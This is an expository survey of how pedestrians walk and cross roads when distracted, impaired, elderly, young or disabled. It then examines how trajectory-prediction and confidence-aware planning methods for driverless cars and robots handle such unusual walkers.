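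Adding distraction of any kind raised the score by about 0.03, or three more correct rankings in every hundred pairs. Adding phone use alone raised it by 0.005, or about one more in 200. Both gains are small, but that doesn't show phones are harmless, because only a minority of walkers used them, and knowing who is on a phone can't much improve the ranking of the majority who aren't. Still, a system that learned to spot only phones would predict little better at intersections like these, and would miss the people who were chatting, whose distraction improved the predictions by much more.

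The length of the longest distraction predicted near-crashes slightly better than the number of distractions or their total duration. It makes sense that one six-second stare at a screen would be more dangerous than three two-second glances.

Phone use appears much more common in people's own reports than in the Changsha recordings. In *Distracted Behavior of Pedestrians While Crossing Street* (2021), Hou, Cheng and colleagues found that 53% of 387 people who answered a Chinese online survey said they used a phone while crossing. Observers count far fewer. In Seattle, 15% of pedestrians were texting or on a call. In New Haven, Connecticut, Violano and colleagues counted 8% of 1,362 people using a device and another 9% wearing earphones. In *Distraction behaviors of pedestrians in the city of Tabriz* (2019), Haghighi, Sadeghi-Bazargan and colleagues filmed 557 people in Iran and found 3.6%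 using a phone.

The survey and the counts can all be right. Someone who texts on one crossing in ten could truthfully answer yes to the survey, but an observer has only a one-in-ten chance of seeing them do it. The survey also counted listening to music, and about four-fifths of its respondents were 30 or younger. A car meets each person on a single crossing, so the observers' figures are a more useful starting point for a prediction system.

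### Whether phones raise injury rates

Showing that phones injure pedestrians is much harder than showing that they change behaviour. Thompson and colleagues could not link the behaviour they observed to injuries, and the Changsha cameras recorded no crashes. The 2020 meta-analysis called establishing the link with crash risk "an essential research need".

*The effect of mobile phone task and age on gait* cites a study of US injury data in which the share of pedestrian accidents due to phones rose from 0.58% in 2004 to 3.67% in 2010. By that study's count, US emergency departments treated 1,506 pedestrians in 2010 for injuries they suffered while using a phone. About 70% of the injuries involved talking and 9% texting, the opposite of what the experiments would suggest. This may be because people texted less in 2010. The count may also include falls and other accidents unrelated to traffic.

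US fatal crash records cited by Ning and colleagues show that the number of pedestrians known to have died because they were distracted by devices, talking or eating rose from 97 in 2010 to 276 in 2019. The 2019 figure equals about 4% of the 7,080 pedestrian deaths from all causes that NHTSA (2026) counted for 2024. The true number could be higher, because investigators may not find out that a pedestrian was using a phone, or lower, because someone looking at a phone when a speeding driver hit them might not have been able to avoid the crash anyway.

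Honolulu and a few other US cities have passed laws to fine people who use a phone while crossing the street, as Transfers Magazine's *Walking on the Wild Side* notes. Bloustein School's *Distracted pedestrians may not be the issue* (2021) presents the opposing view of the transport researchers Kelcie Ralph and Ian Girardeau, who argue that the focus on distracted walking takes attention away from other problems. That focus became popular as US pedestrian deaths rose by 35% between 2008 and 2017.

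The critics seem right that phones can't explain most of that increase, at least on the recorded figures. The total was close to 6,000 by 2016, so a 35% rise means roughly 1,500 extra deaths a year, several times the number recorded as caused by distraction of any kind. But if a texting pedestrian is unlikely to look up, a car's prediction system should allow for that, however small a share of national deaths texting causes.

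### Phone users in a crowd

Distracted people can also make the people around them harder to predict. When two streams of pedestrians meet head-on, they normally sort themselves into lanes. Someone at the front finds a way through and others follow. In *Mutual anticipation can contribute to self-organization in human crowds*, Murakami, Feliciani and colleagues (2021) tested whether lane formation depends on people anticipating each other's movements.

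Researchers filmed two groups of students walking towards each other along a walkway about 30 feet long at the University of Tokyo. In some runs, three students did single-digit sums on their phones as they walked. Greenwood (2021) reports in *If you look at your phone while walking* that this made no difference to how the groups passed each other when the three were at the back of their group. When they were at the front, the whole group slowed sharply and lanes took longer to form.

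The phone users took large sideways steps and dodged people in ways the researchers rarely saw otherwise. The students without phones also moved less smoothly and had trouble avoiding collisions. Murakami and colleagues conclude that people normally cooperate to avoid each other. They suggest that people show where they are about to go by where they look, so when someone is looking at a screen, others have less information about where that person will walk.

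The experiment had more than 50 participants, so the three phone users made up less than 6% of the crowd. At the rates observers counted in New Haven and Seattle, a crowd that size would include between four and eight phone users. The effect therefore doesn't require an unusual number of phone users, although it does seem to depend on where they are in the crowd.

Noticing things late could explain both the large sideways steps and the Canadian finding that distracted people adjust their path less, though the two may seem to conflict. Someone who is watching makes small corrections early, while someone who looks up at the last moment has to make a large one or makes none, since an approaching driver may already have braked. If this is right, a distracted walker's path will look unusually steady until it changes suddenly, and a system that has tracked the steady part will be too confident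 in its predictions.

### Alcohol and drugs

Alcohol appears far more often than phones in the records of pedestrian deaths. The Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents state road safety offices in the US, reports that 29% of pedestrians aged 16 and over who died in 2023 had a blood alcohol concentration of at least 0.08%, the legal limit for driving in almost every state. About 16% of fatal pedestrian crashes involved a driver over the same limit. According to NHTSA, the driver, the pedestrian or both had been drinking in 43% of fatal pedestrian crashes in 2024.

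GHSA (2026) reports that impairment has fallen among pedestrians in nearly every age group but risen sharply among young drivers. It also projects a total of 6,732 pedestrian deaths for 2025, which would be the third yearly fall in a row.

To work out from the 29% figure how much more dangerous it is to walk drunk than sober, we would need to know how many drunk and sober people walk along the same roads at the same hours. If 29% of the people out on those roads late at night were over the limit, the figure would show no extra risk. That seems unlikely, but we can't rule it out from the death records alone.

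Blood tests don't show how a pedestrian was moving. One drunk pedestrian may sway, another may walk steadily into a gap that is too short, and a third may be standing still in the road. Elaine Herzberg, whom Uber's test car killed in Tempe, had a high level of methamphetamine in her blood, but nothing in the car's records suggests that she was walking oddly. A prediction system would need a different forecast for each of these people, and it couldn't choose the right one just from knowing that the person was impaired.

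The Seattle observers also worked only in daylight, at commuting times and over lunch, whereas NHTSA's *Pedestrians* shows that 76% of US pedestrian deaths in 2024 happened in the dark and only 20% in daylight. The observers saw almost no very risky behaviour, such as people running between moving cars. Their figures describe daytime pedestrians such as office workers well, but may not accurately describe the people most likely to be killed by a car.

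### Older people and children

In Seattle, age affected walking speed more than phones did. People who looked 65 or older took 0.87 seconds longer to cross each lane than people aged 18 to 24. Over an average road, that adds up to about three seconds, while texting added just under two. The older pedestrians were no less likely to look both ways.

People who cross slowly can be stranded in the road. Violano and colleagues found that the crossing signals in New Haven were rarely long enough for people with canes, walking frames or wheelchairs. Two people with walking frames, each using a phone, stopped in the middle of the road and were still crossing when the traffic began to move.

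Older people seem to compensate by taking fewer chances. In earlier studies reviewed by Hou and colleagues, they were less likely than younger people to intend to cross in risky situations, and less likely than adolescents or the middle-aged to run a red light. So an older person may choose more cautiously than average but cross more slowly. A model that treats every departure from the expected path as poor judgement would mistake that slowness for a bad decision.

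The same field studies have much less data on children. The Seattle observers recorded only 34 people who looked under 18. Their odds of crossing against the signal were 2.8 times those of young adults, but the sample was so small that the true figure could be anywhere from slightly above 1 to about 7. The Changsha analysis left out everyone who looked younger than 20, partly because it is hard to get consent in the street from adults looking after small children. Neither study would help a car predict what a nine-year-old outside a school will do, and it would be a mistake to use adult figures instead.

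### Turning round in a corridor

Some pedestrian movements are so rare that an observer would need weeks to count them properly. To record such movements, Corbetta, Lee and colleagues (2016), in *Fluctuations around mean walking behaviours in diluted pedestrian flows*, used a depth sensor above a staircase landing between a canteen and a dining area at Eindhoven University of Technology. The sensor ran day and night for 109 working days. They studied people who crossed the landing alone and compared their model with about 72,000 walks, each lasting a little over two seconds.

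Occasionally a walker turned round and went back. The researchers give two rates for this, about one in 1,000 walkers and about one in 450. The second is probably the better estimate, because it comes from a curve fitted to the number of people who passed between one turn and the next. That curve has the shape expected if turns happen independently at a steady rate.

Their model treats the walker's speed along the corridor, *u*, as something that random pushes keep disturbing:

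rate of change of *u* = −4α*u*(*u*² − 1) + random noise

Speeds are in metres per second, and α sets how strongly the walker returns to ordinary walking pace. The first term is zero at +1 and −1, which are that pace in each direction. At speeds in between, it pushes the walker towards the nearer one. The noise usually makes the walker speed up and slow down a little, but occasionally it carries the speed through zero, and the walker then settles into walking the other way.

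Simulated walkers turned round about as often as real ones. The researchers take this as evidence that random disturbances can account for the turns, but the agreement is partly built in, because they set the difficulty of crossing zero velocity to match recorded speeds that included people who had stopped or turned. It is better to read the model as a summary of how often people turned than as an explanation of why. The people on the landing no doubt had reasons, such as a phone call or a forgotten wallet.

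A rate of one in 450 matters for a car in a city because the car passes a great many people. If it tracked 10,000 people a day for about two seconds each, and they turned as often as the people on the landing, between 10 and 22 of them would turn round in that time. The rate on a street could easily be higher, since people there may turn round for shop windows, friends and buses.

The simple walker model from the first section can match how often people turn back, but not what they do next. One turn in 450 walks of just over two metres is about one backward step in a thousand, which the model produces when β is about 3.4. But the model keeps the same goal and chooses each step independently, so it gives three backward steps in a row a probability of about one in a billion, whereas someone who turns back for a wallet will keep walking that way. A model in which the goal has a small chance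 of changing at any moment fits this behaviour much better.

### What a prediction system could use

Walking speed is the easiest of these differences to handle. If a system assumes that a texting pedestrian will cross at the usual undistracted pace, it will predict that they have reached the far kerb when they still have about half a lane to go. But a system that keeps measuring the person's speed can correct this within a second or two without any information about phone use, and the same correction works for older people. Prediction is harder before someone steps off the kerb, when there is no crossing speed to measure and a late start looks the same as a decision to wait.

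Failure to look is also visible, but it is a poor clue to why someone isn't looking. In the Seattle figures, 7% of all pedestrians were texting, compared with only about 10% of those who did not look both ways. Most of the others who did not look both ways were not using a phone. A system might do better to respond to the missing look itself than to infer its cause, because someone who hasn't looked towards an approaching car is less likely to make room for it, whether they are texting or trusting a green light.

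Even a look is uncertain evidence that a pedestrian is aware of traffic. The Seattle observers counted chin turns, so they recorded people who moved only their eyes as not looking. It is more dangerous to make the opposite error and assume that someone who faces a car is fully aware of it, because they can still misjudge its speed.

A handheld phone is easier to see than a hands-free call, although in Seattle people on hands-free calls lost more time. Movement can also hint at distraction. Violano and colleagues review experiments in which people who texted while walking to a remembered target drifted further to the side and covered more distance than others. In another study, phone users changed direction more often and were less likely to acknowledge other people or notice a clown on a unicycle.

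The drift and the changes of direction vary more or less randomly, so a lower β describes them fairly well. It would not help with the slower pace, the late start and the failure to make way for cars, because these are all consistent biases. The Eindhoven study did not test whether anything earlier in a walk predicts that a person will turn round. Unless someone finds such a sign, a system can at least always assign a small probability to a turn.

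## How path-prediction software does on unusual walkers

Trajectory prediction means forecasting the path a person or vehicle will take over the next few seconds. A driverless car needs a forecast for everyone near the road, including people who turn back, stagger or stop halfway across. Researchers usually score prediction software by its average error over many recorded walks, most of them ordinary. A program can therefore score well and still fail badly on unusual walkers, who most need a correct forecast.

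### From destinations to paths

In *Planning-based Prediction for Pedestrians*, Ziebart, Ratliff and colleagues (2009) assume that people act efficiently to reach their destinations. Their method first learns what walkers avoid by looking for penalties that would explain their recorded routes. If most people walk around flower beds, for example, the method assigns a high penalty to walking through one. The software can then predict detours in a garden it has no recordings of.

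This kind of software predicts a person's path by estimating how likely each possible destination is, given the route so far, much as the walker's model did with the door and the kiosk. It rates a destination as less likely if the person's route would be a detour on the way there.

The software then works out likely paths to each destination, favouring efficient ones, and combines them according to those weights. This produces a map of where the person might be at each moment, which a robot can use to plan a route around the most likely places.

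Rehder and Kloeden (2015), in *Goal-Directed Pedestrian Prediction*, treat the pedestrian's destination as unknown and infer it, which turns prediction into a planning problem. In *Pedestrian Prediction by Planning using Deep Neural Networks*, a network assigns probabilities to possible destinations, and a planning stage then predicts the movement towards them. This partly solves the problem of the missing café, because a network can give some probability to a place that nobody listed.

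Many newer networks leave out the explicit planning. They first predict an endpoint, where the person will be when the forecast ends, and then fill in the path. One reason, given in *Goal Driven Long Term Trajectory Prediction* (2021), is that small errors build up when a network predicts one step after another.

In an endpoint-first network, the "goal" is only the person's predicted position at the end of the forecast. At ordinary walking pace, the endpoint of a 1.5-second forecast is about 2 metres away and may be in the middle of a traffic lane, where nobody wants to be. So the network doesn't have to assume that the person is acting sensibly. When a drunk man lurches to the left, his endpoint is further left, and a network could predict that if its training data contained enough similar lurches.

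### How an average hides the few who turn or stop

Two measures of error are standard. Average displacement error (ADE) is the distance between the predicted and actual positions, averaged over every moment in the forecast. Final displacement error (FDE) is that distance at the last moment. In a common test, the software receives eight positions covering 3.2 seconds of a walk and predicts the next twelve, covering 4.8 seconds.

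Suppose that the forecast has a woman walking straight on at 1.25 metres per second, or half a metre per time step. Her errors depend on what she actually does:

| What she does | ADE | FDE |
|---|---|---|
| Walks straight on | 0 m | 0 m |
| Sways up to half a metre either side of the line | Under 0.5 m | At most 0.5 m |
| Stops at once | 3.25 m | 6 m |
| Turns round and walks back | 6.5 m | 12 m |

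If one walker in 450 turned round, as on the staircase landing in Eindhoven, the huge errors in predicting their paths would add only about 1.4 centimetres to the average ADE. Staggering barely raises the ADE even for the person who staggers, though half a metre can be the difference between being on the pavement and being in the road.

Ranking programs by average error can also put them in the wrong order. In a hypothetical test with 1,000 walkers, ten stop suddenly. Program A has an ADE of 0.30 metres for the ordinary walkers but misses all ten stops, while program B predicts the stops perfectly but has an ADE of 0.35 metres for everyone else. Over all 1,000 walkers, A's ADE is 0.33 metres and B's is 0.35, so A ranks higher, although most engineers would rather have B in a car.

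### Assuming that people carry on as they are

The simplest forecast ignores goals and assumes that a person will keep the speed and direction shown by their last two positions. *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* (Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues, 2019) tested this forecast on two standard datasets with 1,950 pedestrians in five places, including university campuses and shopping streets. Its average error was 0.39 metres over the whole predicted path (ADE) and 0.83 metres at the final position (FDE). The two best neural networks that also made a single forecast had ADEs of 0.44 and 0.45 metres.

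Most of constant velocity's lead comes from one place, outside a hotel. Its average displacement error (ADE) there was 0.27 metres, against 0.47 for the network called RED, while in the other four places the two were within 0.02 metres of each other. The networks tested at the hotel had trained on the other four places, where most people walked across the picture, and had learned to expect that direction from pedestrians in general. At the hotel, most people walked up or down the picture.

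The researchers confirmed this by giving a simple network only relative movements and rotating the training paths by random angles. Its average displacement error at the hotel fell from 1.59 metres to 0.30. So the study gives good evidence that assuming constant velocity is hard to beat on average, but weaker evidence that it is better than a well-trained network.

Networks given only a person's latest movement predicted their path as well as networks given the full 3.2 seconds. Even giving the networks the future paths of the 12 nearest people did not improve the forecasts. Goal-based methods use the path so far to choose between destinations, but in a 4.8-second forecast, the person's current direction seems to contain most of what that path could add. A longer history might still show that someone has been swaying, but an average over mostly steady walkers would hardly show the benefit.

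The constant velocity model has weaknesses with unusual walkers. Its largest error in one scene came when a pedestrian suddenly made a sharp turn, which the researchers think nobody could have predicted from earlier movement. The model also treats a brief stagger as a lasting change of direction. If a drunk man lurches 20 centimetres sideways in the last time step, the model predicts that he will be 2.4 metres to the side after 4.8 seconds. The networks may not do much better, since the latest movement had 68% of the influence on one network's forecast and 80% on another's.

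However, a constant-velocity model can do surprisingly well with distracted people. The woman in the earlier example, who is reading her phone and hasn't noticed a car, will probably keep walking, as the model predicts.

### What a goal adds over a few seconds

None of the published networks that Schöller and colleagues tested predicts a destination first, so their result doesn't directly test goal-based prediction. But it does suggest why goals might add little over short periods. Suppose two shop doors are 30 metres ahead of a walker and 5 metres apart. After 1.5 seconds, the straight paths to them are only about 0.3 metres apart, and after 4.8 seconds about 1 metre. By then, we can usually infer from the walker's direction much of what we would learn from knowing the destination.

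Goals should matter more when the walker has to turn, or when the forecast covers a whole journey. *Pedestrian Motion Model Using Non-Parametric Trajectory Clustering and Discrete Transition Points* (2020) tested a model that predicts where a walk will finish. The model's predictions included the true final location 95% of the time, against 39% for constant velocity, which assumes the walker carries on in a straight line at the same speed. The comparison somewhat favors the model, because it could spread its predictions over several places, but constant velocity is still clearly a poor way to predict where people will end up.

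Knittel, Antonello and colleagues (2023) later compared prediction methods using recordings from driverless cars, in *Comparison of Pedestrian Prediction Models from Trajectory and Appearance Data*. They divide the methods into physics, goal and regression methods. Physics methods, such as constant velocity, extend the current motion, and regression methods learn to forecast directly from observations. The researchers reviewed goal methods but did not test any, and they doubt that software can always identify a pedestrian's goal reliably, because there may be so many possible goals.

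At three seconds, constant velocity had a root-mean-square error (an average that gives large misses extra weight) of 0.84 metres. A network that used only past positions had an error of 0.73 metres, 13% less. The researchers thought the many simple movements in the data were hiding differences between the methods, so they built a second test with many more people who changed speed or direction. The errors rose to 1.47 and 1.25 metres, but the network's advantage grew only to 15%.

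Even that lead may be overstated, because the researchers picked the changes of motion by selecting cases where constant velocity was off by at least half a metre on average, which guarantees that constant velocity does badly. The network's advantage is real, but it still falls well short of predicting when someone is about to turn.

*MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* (2026) describes a robot planner that still predicts constant velocity for anyone walking in a straight line and extends the curve for people walking in circles. The forecast has no input for attention, so it is the same for someone who has seen the robot and someone reading a phone if they are moving the same way.

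### Errors for children and older people

*Mitigating Out-of-distribution Challenges in Connected Vehicle-Infrastructure-Pedestrian Systems for Promoting Pedestrian Safety* (Xu and Wang, 2025) examined whether prediction works equally well for different age groups. The recordings came mostly from Toronto, Tokyo and Kremenchuk in Ukraine. Xu and Wang tested two goal-based networks, BiTraP, which predicts a long-term endpoint, and SGNet, which predicts a series of nearer ones. Each network was given half a second of movement and predicted the next 1.5 seconds.

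In the Toronto data, SGNet's mean squared error was 254% higher for children than for adults, and 42% higher for people aged 65 and over. Squaring exaggerates the gaps, and measured as distance, the error was about 88% larger for children and 19% larger for older people. BiTraP's squared error for children was 217% higher than for adults in Toronto, but only 23% higher in the mostly Ukrainian data and 25% in Tokyo.

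The figures for children are uncertain because the Toronto data included only about 17 of them, or 0.9% of the 1,835 pedestrians. One or two very large prediction errors could account for much of the gap between children and adults, and many of the differences between the two groups were not statistically significant.

The evidence that the networks predict older people less accurately looks stronger, with p-values far below one in a trillion for BiTraP in both Toronto and Tokyo. But the researchers cut each recording into overlapping pieces, and treating several pieces of one person's walk as separate evidence makes a result look more certain than it is. In the mostly Ukrainian data, the networks predicted older people better than other adults. Xu and Wang attribute this mainly to noise and quirks of the sample. They may be right, but similar quirks could have widened the gap in Toronto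 and Tokyo.

Distance from the camera may also explain part of the gap. The researchers measured errors in pixels, and a 10-centimetre error covers four times as many pixels when the person is 5 metres from the camera as when they are 20 metres away. Squaring the error makes that a sixteenfold difference. Xu and Wang suspect that the people who labelled the videos tended to mark distant pedestrians as adults when they couldn't tell their age. If so, the children and older people in the data would be closer to the camera on average, and their errors would look larger even if the forecasts were equally good.

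The study has no results for people with disabilities, although the wider project set out to cover them. *X World Accessibility Vision and Autonomy Meet* (2021) found that they were "entirely absent" from large datasets, including those for path prediction. That matters because disability can change how someone crosses. At a junction, a blind pedestrian may take longer to explore the raised markings on the ground.

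### A wheelchair user who travels backwards

A story from Jutta Treviranus suggests that more training data can make the problem worse. Treviranus, who directs a research centre on inclusive design at OCAD University in Toronto, describes in her talk *We Count* how she tested models built to guide automated vehicles through intersections. She used the case of a friend who pushes her wheelchair backwards, effectively but erratically. Every model would have sent the vehicle ahead and run her friend over. The developers told Treviranus to come back when the models had been trained on more examples of people in wheelchairs. When she did, the models made the same decision with greater confidence.

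Treviranus herself calls this story an anecdote in a podcast interview, This is HCD's *Dr. Jutta Treviranus* (2026), and says people have often retold it inaccurately. Her own accounts also differ, since she dates the test to 2015 in the talk and to 2013 in the interview. She doesn't name the models or give figures in either. Her earlier article, *Start your machine learning engines and race to the edge!* (2017), describes a friend, Adam, who has cerebral palsy and propels his wheelchair backwards with his feet, faster than most people walk. It warns that machines are unlikely to understand him but does not mention a test.

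It is still plausible that more data on typical wheelchair users would make a system slower to recognise an unusual one. Suppose a system has data on 50 wheelchair users, all moving forwards. A simple estimate, which adds one imaginary case in each direction, gives a 51-in-52 chance that the next one will move forwards. After 5,000 such cases, the chance is 5,001 in 5,002. Now suppose the next wheelchair user is travelling backwards, and each observation of her is ten times as likely if she is travelling backwards than if she is travelling forwards. The system would need two observations to overturn the estimate based on 50 cases, and four to overturn the one based on 5,000. At a junction, the extra observations could use up time the car needs for braking.

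Both estimates are reasonable for wheelchair users in general. The mistake is to let the general pattern override what this person is visibly doing. A constant-velocity forecast would have followed her movement whichever way the chair faced, though her erratic path would still have caused errors.

### Training on rare paths

Researchers call rare cases the "long tail" of the data. In *SAIL*, Rao, Liao and colleagues (2026) explain that training software to reduce its average error favours common movements, because rare ones contribute so little to the total error. They also point out that unusual movements are sometimes easy to predict and that common ones can be hazardous. Their system therefore labels each path by how hard it is to predict, how close it comes to a collision and how complicated the movement is, and gives the difficult cases more attention in training.

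This approach reduced prediction error on the hardest 1% of cases by up to 28.8% compared with leading alternatives, with competitive accuracy overall. That is a substantial gain, but most of the error remained even in the best result. The cases include vehicles as well as pedestrians, so the gain might come more from better predictions of cars that brake suddenly than of people who stagger.

Another approach is to generate more examples of rare behaviour. *Generative Active Learning for Long-tail Trajectory Prediction via Controllable Diffusion Model* (2025) finds cases that a predictor gets badly wrong, generates new traffic scenes with similar behaviour and trains the predictor on them. This halved the rate of extreme errors. Repeating the original rare cases worked less well because the predictor overfitted to irrelevant details of those scenes. The new scenes are still based on recorded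 behaviour, so if nobody in the data travels backwards in a wheelchair, the method has no such case to start from.

### Clues from the head, hands and body

A person's position shows a change of movement only after it has begun. Their posture may show it sooner, for example when they lean forward before stepping off the kerb. Knittel and colleagues tested two networks that used images of pedestrians, one of which used them to locate the body's joints. When people changed their movement, the joint-based network had an expected error of 1.28 metres at three seconds, compared with 1.46 metres for the network that used only positions. The joint-based network did worse on several other measures.

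A flaw in the data biased the test against the images. The recorded positions sometimes began to move before the person did, probably because someone had smoothed them using later positions. The position-only network therefore had some information about future movement, so the small benefit from posture may be an underestimate.

In *Where Will They Go?*, Xie, Pugeault and colleagues (2026) add gaze, head gestures and hand gestures to a predictor that uses half a second of video. In the Toronto data, these cues cut the squared error at 1.5 seconds from 107 to 92, which reduces the error in distance by about 7%. The scores use the best of 20 forecasts for each person. This is common practice, but it makes the predictor look more accurate than it would be in a car, where there is no way to tell in advance which of the 20 is right.

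Their predictor also makes separate forecasts for crossing and not crossing, which avoids an error that can arise when a network blends the two. Suppose a man at the kerb is equally likely to stand still or to walk 2 metres into the road. The single forecast with the lowest expected squared error puts him 1 metre into the road, where he won't end up in either case.

The researchers use gaze and gestures mainly to infer what a person intends. With a distracted pedestrian, a car would also need to use them to judge what the person has noticed. For example, a man who looks straight ahead while stepping off the kerb clearly intends to cross, but he may not know that a car is coming. The system has no input for a phone in the hand, and the researchers did not report results for distracted people separately. Its improvement is therefore encouraging for pedestrian prediction in general, but we can't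 infer from it how well the system would predict someone who is texting.

Clues from the body can also mislead when the person moves unusually. Adam cranes his neck to look behind him as he travels backwards, so his head and his chair point in different directions. A network trained on ordinary walkers could easily misread either one.

### What learned predictors absorb from their data

A network that learns directly from recorded paths doesn't calculate which action would serve someone's goal, so it doesn't formally assume that people are rational. In practice, it is likely to learn much of the same assumption, because most people in the recordings are walking sensibly towards something and it will tend to predict that the next person will too. The networks at the hotel learned something even cruder, the direction people happened to walk elsewhere.

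An assumption that software learned from data is harder to find and change than one that a designer wrote down. After the Tempe crash, Uber's engineers could see that their software's list of pedestrian goals did not include crossing midblock, and they added it. A learned predictor may have no such list to edit, so the engineers would have to supply examples and check that the forecasts changed. But it can also pick up patterns that no designer would think to list, such as a particular kind of hesitation at the kerb.

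A constant-velocity model avoids both problems because it has no list of goals and learns nothing from other people, but it can never predict a turn. To test whether a network relies too heavily on how ordinary people walk, researchers need recordings of people who walk differently. The Toronto data include about 17 children, so it is hard to test predictions even for this fairly common kind of pedestrian.

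## A robot that lowers its confidence when a person surprises it

A robot can keep a goal-directed model of a person and still check, moment by moment, how well the model fits. Fisac and colleagues tried this with the drone from the first section, whose software models a walking person as heading straight for a place on a list. In one test, the person steps around a coffee spill that the drone can't detect. In another, she heads for a place that isn't on the list. A model with a high, fixed β would keep predicting a straight walk to a listed place, so their drone detects when its predictions are failing and gives her more room.

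### What β measures

β usually describes how rational the person is. Fisac and colleagues read it as a measure of how well the model explains the person's current movement, and call it *model confidence*. The woman who steps round the spill is acting perfectly sensibly, and the fault lies with a model that has no spill in it. The Boltzmann formula stays the same. The difference is that the software keeps re-estimating β while she walks. When the estimate falls, the forecast spreads out and the drone keeps its distance.

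The estimate comes from Bayes' rule, applied this time to β:

new P(β) ∝ P(observed step | β) × old P(β)

Suppose the software allows only two values, β = 0 and β = 5, and starts with 50% on each. The walker from the first section, who is supposed to be going to the door, steps left. That step has a probability of 25% at β = 0 but only about 0.52% at β = 5, so:

P(β = 0 | step left) = (0.25 × 0.5) ÷ (0.25 × 0.5 + 0.0052 × 0.5) ≈ 98%

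After a single sideways step, the software has almost no confidence in its model. Its predicted probabilities for her next step are now 26.5% for forward and about 24.5% for each of the other three directions. In the café example, where β stayed at 2, the predicted probability of another step to the left was only about 6%, even after three steps to the left.

The software can estimate the goal and β together. After a step towards the unlisted café, it would still rate the door as a more likely goal than the kiosk. This would do little harm, because at β = 0 the forecast ignores the goal. Fisac and colleagues used only about ten values of β, spaced on a logarithmic scale, because the update has to run in real time. In a longer account of the method, the doctoral thesis *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bajcsy (2022) found that five values were enough to do much better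 than a fixed β.

Low confidence makes the drone more careful but doesn't help it predict where the person is going. If the person took ten steps to the left, the forecast would still treat left and right as about equally likely. A constant-velocity forecast would have predicted after one step that they would keep going left.

### Why the software has to forget

Each step that fits the model raises confidence in it, and after a long steady walk the software can be so sure of itself that one surprise barely registers. Bajcsy's version prevents this by mixing a little of the starting belief back in before each new observation:

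belief before the next step = (1 − ε) × current belief + ε × starting belief

Here ε is the chance that the model's reliability has changed since the last step. The table shows its effect for the same walker, with ε set to 10% for illustration.

| What the walker has done | P(β = 0) without forgetting | P(β = 0) with forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 50% |
| One step forward | 20% | 20% |
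| Three steps forward | 1.6% | 3.1% |
| Five steps forward | 0.1% | 1.8% |
| Five steps forward, then one left | 6% | 81% |

With forgetting, the software changes its estimate after one step to the left, rather than treating that step as a fluke until a second one follows. But the forecast also never becomes very sharp. At ε = 10%, it always gives each of the four possible next steps at least a 1.25% chance, however long the walker has kept to her line.

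Measuring more often does not necessarily make the robot lose confidence faster. If the software records the same metre to the left as ten steps of 10 centimetres, and β = 5 still stands for high confidence, the probability of β = 0 rises from 50% to only about 70%. Each short step takes the walker only slightly off course, so the model barely treats it as a mistake. A designer who changes the measurement rate therefore also has to choose new values of β.

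### The coffee-spill test

The drone's planner rejects a path if, at any moment, the person has more than a 1% chance of being close enough for a collision. It adds a margin for how far the drone might stray from its planned path.

The 1% limit applies to each moment separately, so the risk over the whole flight can be higher. A path with a 0.5% risk at each of 100 moments would pass, but if those risks were independent, the chance of a collision would be about 39%. The risks are far from independent, because a person who is out of the way now will probably still be out of the way a tenth of a second later, but the total could easily be above 1%. Fisac and colleagues accept that their approximation is optimistic and rely on the drone to keep replanning as new forecasts come in.

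The researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people, then played the recordings back while a simulated drone flew to its own goal. They compared the adaptive method with two drones whose confidence was fixed, one at β = 0.05 and the other at β = 10. When people walked straight to a known goal, all three did about equally well. When people stepped around the spill, the adaptive drone almost always kept a safe distance and reached its goal sooner than the other two, which both came closer to the person. When people headed for an unknown goal, the three kept similar distances, but the adaptive drone was several seconds faster.

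The drone with β = 0.05 came closer to people at the spill, which is odd because it had the least confidence in its forecasts. This may be because a nearly random forecast spreads the probability very thinly. At β = 0, the walker has a 25% chance of stepping left each time, but only a 0.4% chance (1 in 256) of doing it four times in a row. That is below the 1% limit, so the planner could send the drone to the spot she will reach if she keeps going left. Bajcsy describes the same effect in the real system, where the share of reachable places that stay above the limit shrinks as the forecast extends further ahead.

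The results support adapting β over fixing it at either extreme, but the test didn't include a fixed value in the middle, which would have been harder to beat. The people were recorded, so they couldn't react to the drone. Every surprise was a sensible move by someone with a reason the drone's model left out, and nobody in the test was distracted or drunk.

### Faster forecasts for more people

The software in early systems was so slow that robots had to move slowly, and demonstrations with real people involved at most two. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) moved the calculation to a graphics processor. The software simulates 8,192 possible futures for a person in parallel, each starting with a goal and a value of β drawn from the current beliefs, and counts where the simulated people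 end up.

This gives 125 forecasts a second for one person. The reported 300-fold speed-up is relative to plain Python code on an ordinary processor. Relative to compiled code on the same processor, the speed-up is about 29-fold. In a room of 9.6 by 5.4 metres, a wheeled robot moved among up to five people at an average of 0.7 metres per second, with 11 forecasts a second for the whole group. With two people and a different planner, it reached 1.1 metres per second.

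The trials also included some near misses, which Lu and colleagues attribute to tracking errors and mismatches between the model and the people. Some forecasts predicted that people would walk through obstacles. Speed helps a robot respond sooner after a surprise, but the robot still can't use evidence that the person hasn't yet given.

### A distracted walker at the kerb

Suppose the woman from the first section is still walking to the kerb, reading her phone, and hasn't noticed a driverless car approaching at 30 mph. The car's model has her goal right but penalises collisions, so it expects her to stop at the kerb.

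The model correctly predicts every step she takes towards the kerb, so the software's confidence keeps rising and is highest just before the forecast fails. If stepping off the kerb is as improbable under the model as the walker's step to the left, the table gives the result. The car's software stays confident after her first step into the road unless it uses forgetting, in which case its confidence drops immediately, but only once she has taken that step. At an ordinary pace, a one-metre step takes about 0.8 seconds, and the car covers 11 metres in that time. A heavier penalty for collisions would make the step more improbable under the model and the drop in confidence sharper, but no earlier.

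Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, calculated the fastest a confidence-aware system could detect that its model of a person is wrong. They simulated a person in a bookshop whom the robot expects to walk to the door, and allowed two values of β, 0 and 1. Even if the person moves in the most revealing way possible, the software needs between 0.9 and 2.72 seconds to assign 90% probability to β being 0. Detection is fastest in the open space near the door, where the person can walk directly away from the door, and slowest in a cramped corner, where every available move could be the start of a route to it.

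A car at 30 mph travels between 12 and 36 metres in those times. The figures would be different on a street, with another walking speed and other values of β. They also assume that the software starts with no bias for or against its model. The researchers found that detection takes longer when the software starts with high confidence in the model, as it would after a pedestrian's long, steady walk to the kerb.

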